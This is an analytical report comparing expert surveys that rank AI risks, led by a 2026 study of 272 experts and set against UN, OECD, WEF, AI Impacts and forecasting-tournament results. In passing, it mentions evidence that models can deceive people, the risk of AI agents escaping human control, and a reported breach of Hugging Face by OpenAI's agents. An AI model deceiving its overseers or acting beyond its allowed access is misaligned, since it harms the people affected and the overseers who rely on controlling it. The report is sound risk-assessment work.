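In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published 272 experts' assessments of 24 AI risks. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity. Misalignment ranked below the top five, although the experts gave it a higher chance of causing a catastrophe than false information, which ranked fifth. Estimates of risks such as loss of control depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is put.

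### The experts and their fields

To recruit experts, the researchers emailed people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They invited 826 people by the first two methods, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts presumably came through the last two. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do.

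Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most (228) had both. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Only three people were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa, so the results are weak evidence of what experts in those two regions would rank highest. Of those who described their employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies that build the most advanced models.

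The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. In the later rounds, the survey form was pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may also have encouraged people to leave them unchanged. The last round ended about eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the ratings of misalignment and multi-agent risks don't reflect that breach.

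Experts rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only in fields where they said they had relevant knowledge. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight fields. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Several technical risks had many raters, with 127 for robustness, 125 for misalignment and 120 for dangerous capabilities, compared with 66 for inequality and unemployment. In effect, 24 overlapping panels each rated one risk. Differences in ratings between risks may therefore partly reflect who rated them, particularly if specialists tend to worry most about their own subject.

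### How they scored severity

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years, to late 2030. MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full scale. It covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

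| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
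| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The other areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human rights and privacy. The researchers told experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the highest level any of them reached. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic. The researchers acknowledge that the entries in one row may not be equally bad.

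The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" losses, which start at $100 billion. In a pilot with six experts, catastrophic losses started at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold without extending the "severe" level to meet it. They decided against adding a sixth level because they thought it would make the survey harder to answer without making the results much more precise.

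The study's best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. That harm can accumulate over several years and need not be a single event with a million deaths. For example, one expert on discrimination wrote that mitigations would struggle to keep the losses under $20 billion a year. Five years of such losses would reach the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion.

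The question also left room for disagreement about which harms to attribute to AI. One panellist asked whether the researchers meant all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. A reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a related objection in a comment on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the researchers. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, since AI may have become associated with all of them as it spreads. Suppose cybercrime would cost $90 billion over five years without AI and $110 billion with it. An expert who counts the whole $110 billion would call the loss catastrophic, but the extra $20 billion alone falls into the gap between two levels.

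### Five risks almost level at the top

The researchers calculated each risk's mean severity by averaging the five severity levels, weighted by the share of points each level received. The table shows the five highest means under "business as usual", where organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further AI-specific precautions. The expert count is the number who claimed expertise in the field.

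| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

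The means of the top five risks are within 0.05 points of each other on a scale from 1 to 5. If four of the 71 experts on false information had each raised their average by one level, that risk would have moved from fifth place to first. A government can therefore learn almost nothing from the order within the top five. Saeri and colleagues don't follow this order strictly either. Their executive summary names four leading risks but leaves out competitive dynamics, which has the joint-highest mean.

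The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals are wide. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is larger than chance would usually produce, but that the 4.9-point gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is not. The intervals measure how far the averages might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate the experts' estimates are.

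A 21.5% chance is also the average of the points that experts gave to the top level, not the share of experts who predict a catastrophe. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, describes the figure as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic", but experts did not have to choose one level. They disagreed most about how many points to give the top level. Saeri and colleagues report sharp differences, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

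Only one of the five risks, dangerous capabilities, is plainly technical, because it belongs to the AI system itself. Weapons and cyberattacks, as the researchers define them, require a person to use AI as a weapon, while competitive dynamics and the concentration of power are economic and social. False information is harder to classify. The researchers define it as incorrect information that AI systems spread inadvertently, which largely results from the hallucinations that other panels list under unreliability.

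Competitive dynamics, the race between developers, is unusual in the group. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Experts who rated it highly were presumably thinking of unsafe systems that companies might rush out. Harm from those systems could also count under dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

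### Misalignment and the other technical risks

The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. They gave competitive dynamics about the same chance and false information only 12.8%, yet both have a higher mean severity than misalignment. Two invented sets of estimates show how this can happen.

| Risk | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
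|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 3% | 9% | 41% | 34% | 13% | 3.45 |
| Misalignment | 10% | 14% | 30% | 29% | 17% | 3.29 |

In this example, misalignment is more likely to be catastrophic but also more likely to cause little harm, and the low-harm outcomes lower its mean.

The experts' comments suggest that opinions on misalignment were divided in this way, so an average would describe neither side well. In the third round, participants saw one another's comments and an AI-generated summary of the reasoning in them. Some pointed to evidence that models can deceive people, and expected systems to be able to carry out long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure on their own by 2030. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own, and that any harm comes from the human values built into it. One doubted that developers had yet made a system advanced enough to form its own goals.

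Readers can easily confuse a risk's mean severity with its probability of catastrophe, as press coverage of the study shows. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five risks with the highest mean severity but presents them as standing out for their higher probabilities of catastrophe. The list includes false information, which has a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, and omits misalignment, which has about 17%. MIT's interactive chart makes this mistake less likely because it sorts risks by their probability of catastrophe and lets users switch to the mean.

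Misalignment may also have ranked below dangerous capabilities because of how the researchers defined the categories. Their dangerous capabilities category includes harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. A misaligned system would almost certainly need some dangerous capability to kill a million people, so most catastrophes due to misalignment would fit both categories. The broader category should therefore have the higher probability, as it does, even if experts regard misalignment as the main reason to fear capable systems.

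The other technical risks (lack of robustness, lack of transparency, the security of AI systems and multi-agent risks) are also outside the top five. Under pragmatic mitigations, the study's second scenario, the experts gave each a chance of catastrophic harm between 5% and 10%. Most of the failures in this group, such as wrong answers and hijacked chatbots, already happen every day, which probably makes it easier for experts to imagine moderate losses than a global disaster.

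The panel may still have taken multi-agent risks seriously despite their position in the ranking. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes a participant who asked who could audit agents distributed across the United States, Europe and Asia. If 100 or 200 of them were linked, the participant said, "no one would know what was going on". Experts asked the same question now, after the breach of Hugging Face, might well rate multi-agent risks higher.

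The classification that the researchers used puts AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer harm, in the same domain as misalignment, but none of the ten areas of harm covers damage to an AI system. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, but several wrote that they could not do this sensibly. The researchers omit the risk from their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

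### What mitigations would change

The pragmatic-mitigations scenario assumes that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description this general because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the answers on a number whose practical meaning even specialists did not know. Pilot participants took the description to mean realistic, near-term measures. But one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a licensing system, so part of the difference between answers for the two scenarios reflects the different policies experts had in mind.

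Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks that had started highest.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
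| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the larger reductions. Experts may believe that mitigations work better against these risks. Companies and governments may already have begun to introduce some of the mitigations. Or the estimates may have fallen further because they started higher. For example, if mitigations removed 45% of every risk, a 20% chance would drop by 9 percentage points and a 10% chance by only 4.5, even though the mitigations worked equally well on both.

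The study cannot separate these reasons, but there is a hint in the last column of the table. The estimate for misalignment fell more than the one for the concentration of power, although both started at about the same level, so their starting levels can hardly explain the difference. Perhaps the experts think that engineers can do more about misalignment than governments will do about the concentration of power. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance.

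Two non-technical risks from outside the first list's top five rank near the top of this second list. Even with cheap precautions in place, the experts still gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%, compared with 9% for misalignment. Concentration of power also stayed above 10%, as did weapons and cyberattacks. A government that expects to take the cheap precautions anyway should pay more attention to this list than to the first, because it estimates the danger that would remain.

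In their comments, the experts gave reasons for the change in order. One wrote that data centres and large models would keep consuming energy, and another that inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems. Filtering a chatbot's output cannot change who owns the data centre or who loses a job. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, concludes that such risks may call for competition policy and labour protections alongside technical solutions.

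The exact order is again uncertain because at most 34 experts rated environmental harm. If two of them had given catastrophe 50 points instead of none, the average would have risen by about three points, as much as the gap between environmental harm and misalignment. The safer conclusion is that, on this panel's estimates, basic precautions bring the leading technical risks down to roughly the level of several economic and social ones.

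### The risks that worried experts most

The researchers also asked a simpler question, which let every expert choose from all 24 risks and pick up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%.

The table compares the five leading risks on three measures.

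| Place | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Among experts' top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Dangerous capabilities (12%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (12%) | Concentration of power (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Environmental harm (12%) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
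| 4 | Concentration of power (3.47) | Inequality and unemployment (11%) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Concentration of power (11%) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Three risks appear in every column: dangerous capabilities (a technical risk), weapons and cyberattacks (misuse), and the concentration of power (an economic and social risk). This is the most dependable part of the ranking because it holds across different scenarios, questions and groups of respondents.

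Two risks to public information appear only in the third column. Disinformation and influence covers deliberate campaigns to manipulate the public. Loss of consensus reality occurs when people see so much personalised misinformation that they no longer agree on basic facts. Overreliance on AI rose even further, from 20th by severity to eighth as a concern.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that are prominent outside their own fields, or may care about things the severity scale does not measure. The wording probably mattered too, because a person can be most concerned about a harm that is certain and close even if it is unlikely to kill a million people. One expert chose biased systems, misinformation and scams because they were already doing damage and did not depend on speculative breakthroughs.

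### Who would suffer and who should act

The experts next considered seven groups, from the companies that build AI to the people it affects. They rated how vulnerable each group was to each risk, considering its exposure and how badly the harm would hurt it. They also rated how responsible each group was for addressing the risk, based on whether it ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm.

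| Group | Typical vulnerability (median, 1 to 5) | Typical responsibility (median, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected members of the public | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Users of AI | 4 to 5 | At most moderate |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | | 4 to 5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

The public and users would therefore bear most of the harm, while developers and governments have most of the responsibility for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same division exists in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's engines, so society relies on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the manufacturer careful. Comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

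The researchers add that developers and governments could fail together. Competition penalises a company that slows down to make its product safer, and gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at roughly 17% for competitive dynamics and 14% for governance failure, the risk that regulation does not keep up with AI. If the first leads to the second, governments may be least able to restrain companies when competition is most intense.

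Some participants objected to placing so much responsibility on developers. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that if society blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives, and a determined attacker would use a club instead. Another expert preferred a comparison with social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are best placed to stop them. The social media comparison is stronger for hidden flaws such as backdoors, which users cannot find or repair, while the knife comparison is stronger when a user deliberately gets round a model's safeguards.

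A third expert thought the panel underestimated cloud computing providers. These companies influence the availability and cost of models and checking tools, and a small developer may simply turn on the provider's bias detector and trust it. The study's category may have hidden this influence because it combines suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power, whose responsibilities differ.

The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy, and rated information (including publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), finance and national security highest. National security was most exposed to dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and finance to fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems. Health care received a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels, restaurants and farms had lower ratings because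 they use less AI.

The researchers checked whether the experts had reached a consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, but they give two versions of the consensus rule. Both require at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% of answers to be exactly on the median, while the supplement requires more than 50%. Suppose 100 experts rate a group's vulnerability, and 7 give it a 2, 18 a 3, 55 a 4 and 20 a 5. The median is 4, with 93 answers within one point of it and 55 exactly on it, so the group meets the supplement's rule but not the methods section's.

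The researchers found consensus among the experts on 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ratings. Part of this contrast comes from the consensus rule. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the answers must be 5, so the rating automatically meets the 50% requirement, whereas a rating with a median of 3 may not.

The order of the 24 risks comes from averaging the 272 experts' separate estimates. The researchers did not test for consensus on severity, because the experts had spread their points over several levels, so the order is not one the experts agreed on.

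### Dangerous does not mean urgent

Saeri and colleagues list several limits to their results. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. The 24 categories are also broad. For example, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, though a government would need very different policies for each. Finer categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also cautions against adding up the probabilities, since the categories overlap and one disaster may lead to another.

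The most important omission for anyone setting priorities is tractability, or how much a given effort would reduce each risk. The pragmatic-mitigations scenario comes closest to measuring it, but the researchers did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to cut either the chance of one catastrophe from 20% to 19% or the chance of an equally bad one from 10% to 4%. A ranking by danger would put the first risk on top, but spending the money on the second would prevent six times as much expected harm.

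## Do other expert groups reach the same order?

Other groups of experts broadly agree with the 272-expert panel that false information, the misuse of AI and concentrated power are among the leading risks. They agree much less about technical risks. Misaligned objectives are fourth of ten on a 2024 OECD list, while respondents to a UN survey that year put unintended actions by autonomous systems 13th of 14. But the groups answered very different questions, so they may have disagreed less than their lists suggest.

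### The UN survey of May 2024

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which advised the UN Secretary-General until 2024, requested a survey of experts for its final report. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran this survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. The office invited people from its own network and the advisory body's, then used referrals to reach regions that seldom take part in such surveys. Half the respondents belonged to the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Another 67 were African nationals, far more than on the 272-expert panel.

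The experts rated their concern that harms from AI in each of 14 areas would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" over the next 18 months. The scale ran from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Damage to the integrity of information came first, with 78% concerned or very concerned. States' use of AI in armed conflict followed with 75%, then inequalities in the control and ownership of AI with 74%, and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors with 72%.

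Three of the 14 areas were technical. Inaccurate information in critical fields, such as a wrong diagnosis from a medical system, ranked eighth by average rating and concerned 58% of respondents. Unintended autonomous actions, including the loss of human control over an agent, ranked 13th and concerned 42%. Unintended interactions among several AI systems, such as trading programs that set off a crash, ranked last and concerned 38%. Harm to workers, a non-technical area, ranked 12th.

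The 18 months ended in November 2025, so the later breach of Hugging Face does not prove that the respondents misjudged the period they had in mind. Of those who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six did name agentic systems among the trends likely to have the most surprising or significant effect on AI risk by 2025.

### The OECD's ten priority risks

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures began a survey of its members in August 2023. They rated 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024). For the main question, members scored how important it was for governments to focus on each item, from 0 to 10. They had to consider both the size of the potential impact and its probability. A score of 8 meant that an item was among the most important issues for governments, and 10 meant that it was the most important of all.

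Members also rated each item's "actionability", or how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if the political will existed. The OECD suggested they think 10 to 20 years ahead. A zero meant governments had no meaningful way to reduce a risk, and a ten meant they could almost certainly remove nearly all of it. This rating comes closer to measuring tractability than anything in the 272-expert study.

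OECD staff then described desirable and undesirable futures using items that ranked in the top fifth by importance and the top half by actionability. This would have excluded a grave risk that governments could do little about. Several members asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant a problem was hard to solve, not that it deserved low priority.

By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and the list had shrunk to 38 risks, according to a later summary from the OECD (2024). The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), published that November, discusses ten of them as priorities. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, a short guide to that report, numbers the ten as follows:

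1. Sophisticated cyber threats
2. Manipulation and disinformation
3. Competitive race dynamics
4. Misaligned objectives
5. Excessive concentration of power
6. Incidents and disasters in critical systems
7. Invasive surveillance
8. Governments' inability to keep up with the technology
9. Opacity and lack of accountability
10. Worsening inequality

Misaligned objectives, incidents in critical systems and opacity are all at least largely technical risks. The guide does not state that the numbers are ranks, though, so the fact that misalignment is listed fourth may mean only that it was one of the ten. The OECD's category also covers more than agents that escape their makers' control. Its example is a program that screens job applications and repeats the discrimination in past hiring decisions, a risk the AI Risk Repository would probably classify as discrimination. Job loss is not among the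 ten risks, although preparing workers for disruption is one of the report's ten policy priorities.

Some members distrusted the early results. They thought people tend to favour what they already know, and that AI safety had scored well partly because it is easy to grasp. Nobody tested this, and the same bias could affect any of the surveys discussed here.

### AI as one entry among many

Other surveys rank AI against threats such as war and disease. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and civil society, who rated the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation, a separate entry that covers much more than AI, came second over two years and fourth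 over ten.

The UN has produced a similar ranking. The *United Nations Global Risk Report 2024*, released in July 2025, is based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Respondents judged how important each risk was and how well multilateral institutions had prepared for it. Eleven risks stood out as both very important and poorly prepared for, including three technological ones: a breakdown of cybersecurity, negative outcomes of AI and other frontier technologies, and the concentration of power through technology.

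The respondents also chose misinformation and disinformation as the risk most likely to occur in 2024, AI and frontier technologies for 2025 to 2031, and a new pandemic for 2032 to 2039.

Both surveys show that experts who consider many kinds of danger take AI seriously. But they don't rank the risks within AI, because a single entry covers faulty hospital software, an agent that disobeys its developer, and mass layoffs. A minister who read that AI ranked fifth could not tell whether to hire security engineers or expand unemployment insurance.

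### What AI researchers worry about

AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, released its latest survey in September 2026. In the previous survey, 2,778 researchers judged how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, with 86% of the researchers believing it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed with 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, each concerned 73%, and worsening economic inequality concerned 71%. None of these five scenarios requires an AI system to malfunction, so the researchers, at least in 2023, were more worried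 about what others would do with AI systems than about the systems malfunctioning.

### The orders side by side

The table compares the six exercises.

| Exercise | What the experts judged | Period | Leading risks | Place of the technical risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: 272 experts, late 2025 | Severity without further precautions | 5 years | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities joint first; misalignment outside the top five |
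| United Nations Pulse Check: 348 experts, May 2024 | Concern that harms would grow | 18 months | Damage to information; armed conflict; unequal control of AI | Inaccurate information 8th, autonomous actions 13th, multi-agent interactions 14th |
| OECD expert group: survey from August 2023, list published November 2024 | Importance for governments | No fixed period | Cyber threats; disinformation; race dynamics | Misaligned objectives 4th, incidents in critical systems 6th, opacity 9th, if the numbers are ranks |
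| World Economic Forum: over 1,300 experts, report of 2026 | Severity of 33 global risks | 2 and 10 years | Geoeconomic confrontation (2 years); extreme weather (10 years) | No separate entries; AI as a whole 30th, then 5th |
| UN Global Risk Report, as summarised by IISD: over 1,100 people, report for 2024 | Importance, preparedness and likelihood | To 2050 | Misinformation (2024); AI and frontier technologies (2025 to 2031) | No separate entries |
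| AI Impacts: 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Concern each scenario deserves | 30 years | False information; manipulation of opinion; dangerous tools | None in the first five |

In all four exercises that list AI risks separately, the top five risks include false or manipulated information, the concentration of power or wealth, and cyberattacks or other misuse. Technical risks rank anywhere from joint first to last.

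### Why the orders differ

The order can change a great deal depending on the period considered, most clearly in the World Economic Forum's survey. The same people rated the same list on the same scale, and AI ranked 25 places higher over ten years than over two.

An expert can change her order in this way without changing her mind about the risks. Suppose she thinks severe job losses have a 5% chance of starting in any given year. She puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 1% in the first year, but expects it to double every year as systems improve. Over one year, job losses are five times as likely. Over five years, the chance of job losses is about 23% and the chance of a loss of control is about 28%, so the order reverses.

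The UN and OECD lists probably differ partly because they cover different periods. The UN asked its respondents about the next 18 months, whereas the OECD group deliberately looked further ahead. Risks that depend on more capable systems will usually rank higher over a longer period.

Question wording also affects the rankings. The UN asked about concern that harms would grow, so a doctor who thought wrong medical answers were already common and would stay about that common could reasonably have given them a low score. The 272 experts instead answered the question "how likely is each of the following levels of harm", which MIT FutureTech reproduces. Their order changed when they named their top concerns, though that question also covered risks outside their own fields.

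AI Impacts ran a cleaner test by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Its median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and its median was 10%. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Wording could move a technical risk up or down a ranking in the same way.

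The list of options also limits which risks can rank first. The UN's list had no entry for dangerous capabilities or for the race between developers, two of the leading risks in the 272-expert ranking. It split the deliberate use of AI into four entries by who was responsible: non-state groups, states at war, states acting against individuals, and companies. Testing the effect of these choices would require giving half of a panel the UN's 14 areas and the other half the Repository's 24 risks, so the published data are not enough.

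The advisory body itself called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand" and preferred to start with the people who might suffer. Of the 188 respondents who gave meaningful answers to an open question about who was most at risk, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. A council that organised its work by group of people instead of type of failure might avoid deciding whether misalignment outranks inequality, but it would still have to choose which group to put first.

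Differences in membership are easier to examine because the UN published separate results for several groups. The table shows where six of the 14 risks ranked in each group by average rating.

| Risk | Western group | Other regions | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unequal control and ownership of AI | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
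| Harm to workers | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Unintended multi-agent interactions | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Women were more concerned than men about all 14 risks, but both groups ranked the two risks from autonomous systems last. Western and non-Western respondents did the same. When the respondents are divided into five regions, both risks are in the bottom three in every region, although Eastern Europe had only 13 respondents. The 272-expert panel's lack of Africans and Latin Americans is therefore unlikely to explain why it ranked technical risks higher than the UN's respondents did.

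Inaccurate information moved more, from ninth to sixth, because respondents outside the Western group rated it 0.35 points higher on the five-point scale. One reason may be that chatbots work less well in many of the languages spoken in their countries. A panel drawn mostly from North America and Europe could underestimate the risk from ordinary unreliability.

Technical knowledge made almost no difference to the ratings. The 127 respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI rated unintended autonomous actions 0.05 points below the overall average, and the other 221 rated them 0.03 points above it. Both groups matched the average on multi-agent interactions. None of the 14 ratings from the AI developers was more than 0.2 points from the average. This counts against the idea that technical risks rank low only because outsiders don't understand them. But the United Nations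 did not report separate results for people who study AI safety, who may rate the risks differently from people who build AI.

Timing could also explain part of the difference, since the 272 experts answered more than a year after the UN's respondents and had seen much more capable systems. No group has published answers to the same list from both dates. The UN has promised a second Global Risk Report by December 2026 to track changes in perception, which should at least show how opinions of AI as a whole have changed.

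### Can the percentages be taken literally?

Two groups could agree on the order of risks and still disagree about their size. Size affects policy because many risk management frameworks set a level of risk that society should not accept. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would often count as intolerable and could trigger compulsory precautions. Most of the risks in their study reached that level under business as usual.

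The experts' percentages would be calibrated if events they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but nobody can check it for AI catastrophes because there are no past cases. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their averages represent "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that biases may have inflated them. They add that the averages are broadly consistent, within an order of magnitude, with estimates from forecasting platforms. That range is wide: an estimate of about 2% would be within an order of magnitude of 21.5%.

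In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower figures. It brought together specialists in several dangers, including AI, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, compared with the 272 experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

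The definitions of catastrophe differed greatly. In the tournament, it meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. For the 272 experts, 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough. That sum is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, so an event could qualify without most people noticing much change in their lives.

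A rough calculation shows how much the definition could matter. If the chance of a disaster that kills at least 1 million people is 21.5%, and each tenfold increase in the death toll makes a disaster four times less likely, the chance of at least 800 million deaths is about 0.4%, close to the tournament's highest figure. If the factor is 14 instead of four, the chance is about 0.01%, the tournament's lowest figure. Nobody knows the right factor for AI, and many of the 272 experts may have been thinking of money instead of deaths. The stricter definition could account for the whole gap, so the tournament does not show that the 272 experts were wrong.

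But two other differences should have made the tournament's estimates higher. It covered AI as a whole instead of one risk out of 24, and about eight years instead of five.

### Specialists and superforecasters

Everyone in the tournament used the same definition, so the definition cannot explain their disagreement. Specialists gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and superforecasters gave 0.01%, a 35-fold difference. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median estimate was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

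Superforecasters have been right unusually often on questions such as elections and wars, and most specialists have no comparable record. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar events happened in the past, then adjust. Many also have no career or reputation that depends on AI being dangerous.

The specialists may have been a biased group. People who find AI frightening are more likely to study its risks, and then more likely to answer a survey about them. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 specialists, of whom 300 put the chance of some catastrophe at 30% and the other 700 put it at 5%. The average for all 1,000 is 12.5%. If 40% of the worried group reply but only 20% of the others do, the average of the replies is 16.5%. Such a bias could easily change the order of two risks with similar scores. It would have to be far more extreme to produce a 35-fold difference, for example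 if nearly everyone with a low estimate had stayed out of the field.

Specialists know how the systems work and what researchers are about to try. Past frequencies help little with a technology that has no close precedent. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within a year or so, and on events common enough for luck to average out. Someone who can tell a 30% chance of a change of government from a 40% chance may not be able to tell a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance for a disaster that has never occurred.

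In June 2024, the OECD's foresight staff described a planned comparison between members of its expert group and a crowd of superforecasters. With support from the forecasting company Hypermind, both groups would estimate the probability of the same future benefits and risks. The organisers regarded the exercise as an experiment because the OECD had not used the method before.

### Who underestimated AI progress?

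Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the technology, the superforecasters more than the specialists.

Across all the tournament questions that had come due by mid-2025, on subjects from AI to climate technology, the Forecasting Research Institute found that neither the specialists nor the other group was reliably more accurate. It also found that people with accurate short-term forecasts were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so a council could not have used the short-term results to decide whose long-term fears to trust.

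In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress, as experts did in the tournament. If so, the 272 experts may also have pictured weaker systems than those that will exist in 2030. That would be a reason to raise their estimates for dangerous capabilities and misalignment more than their estimates for inequality. The first two risks depend directly on what AI can do, while inequality depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and who owns those firms.

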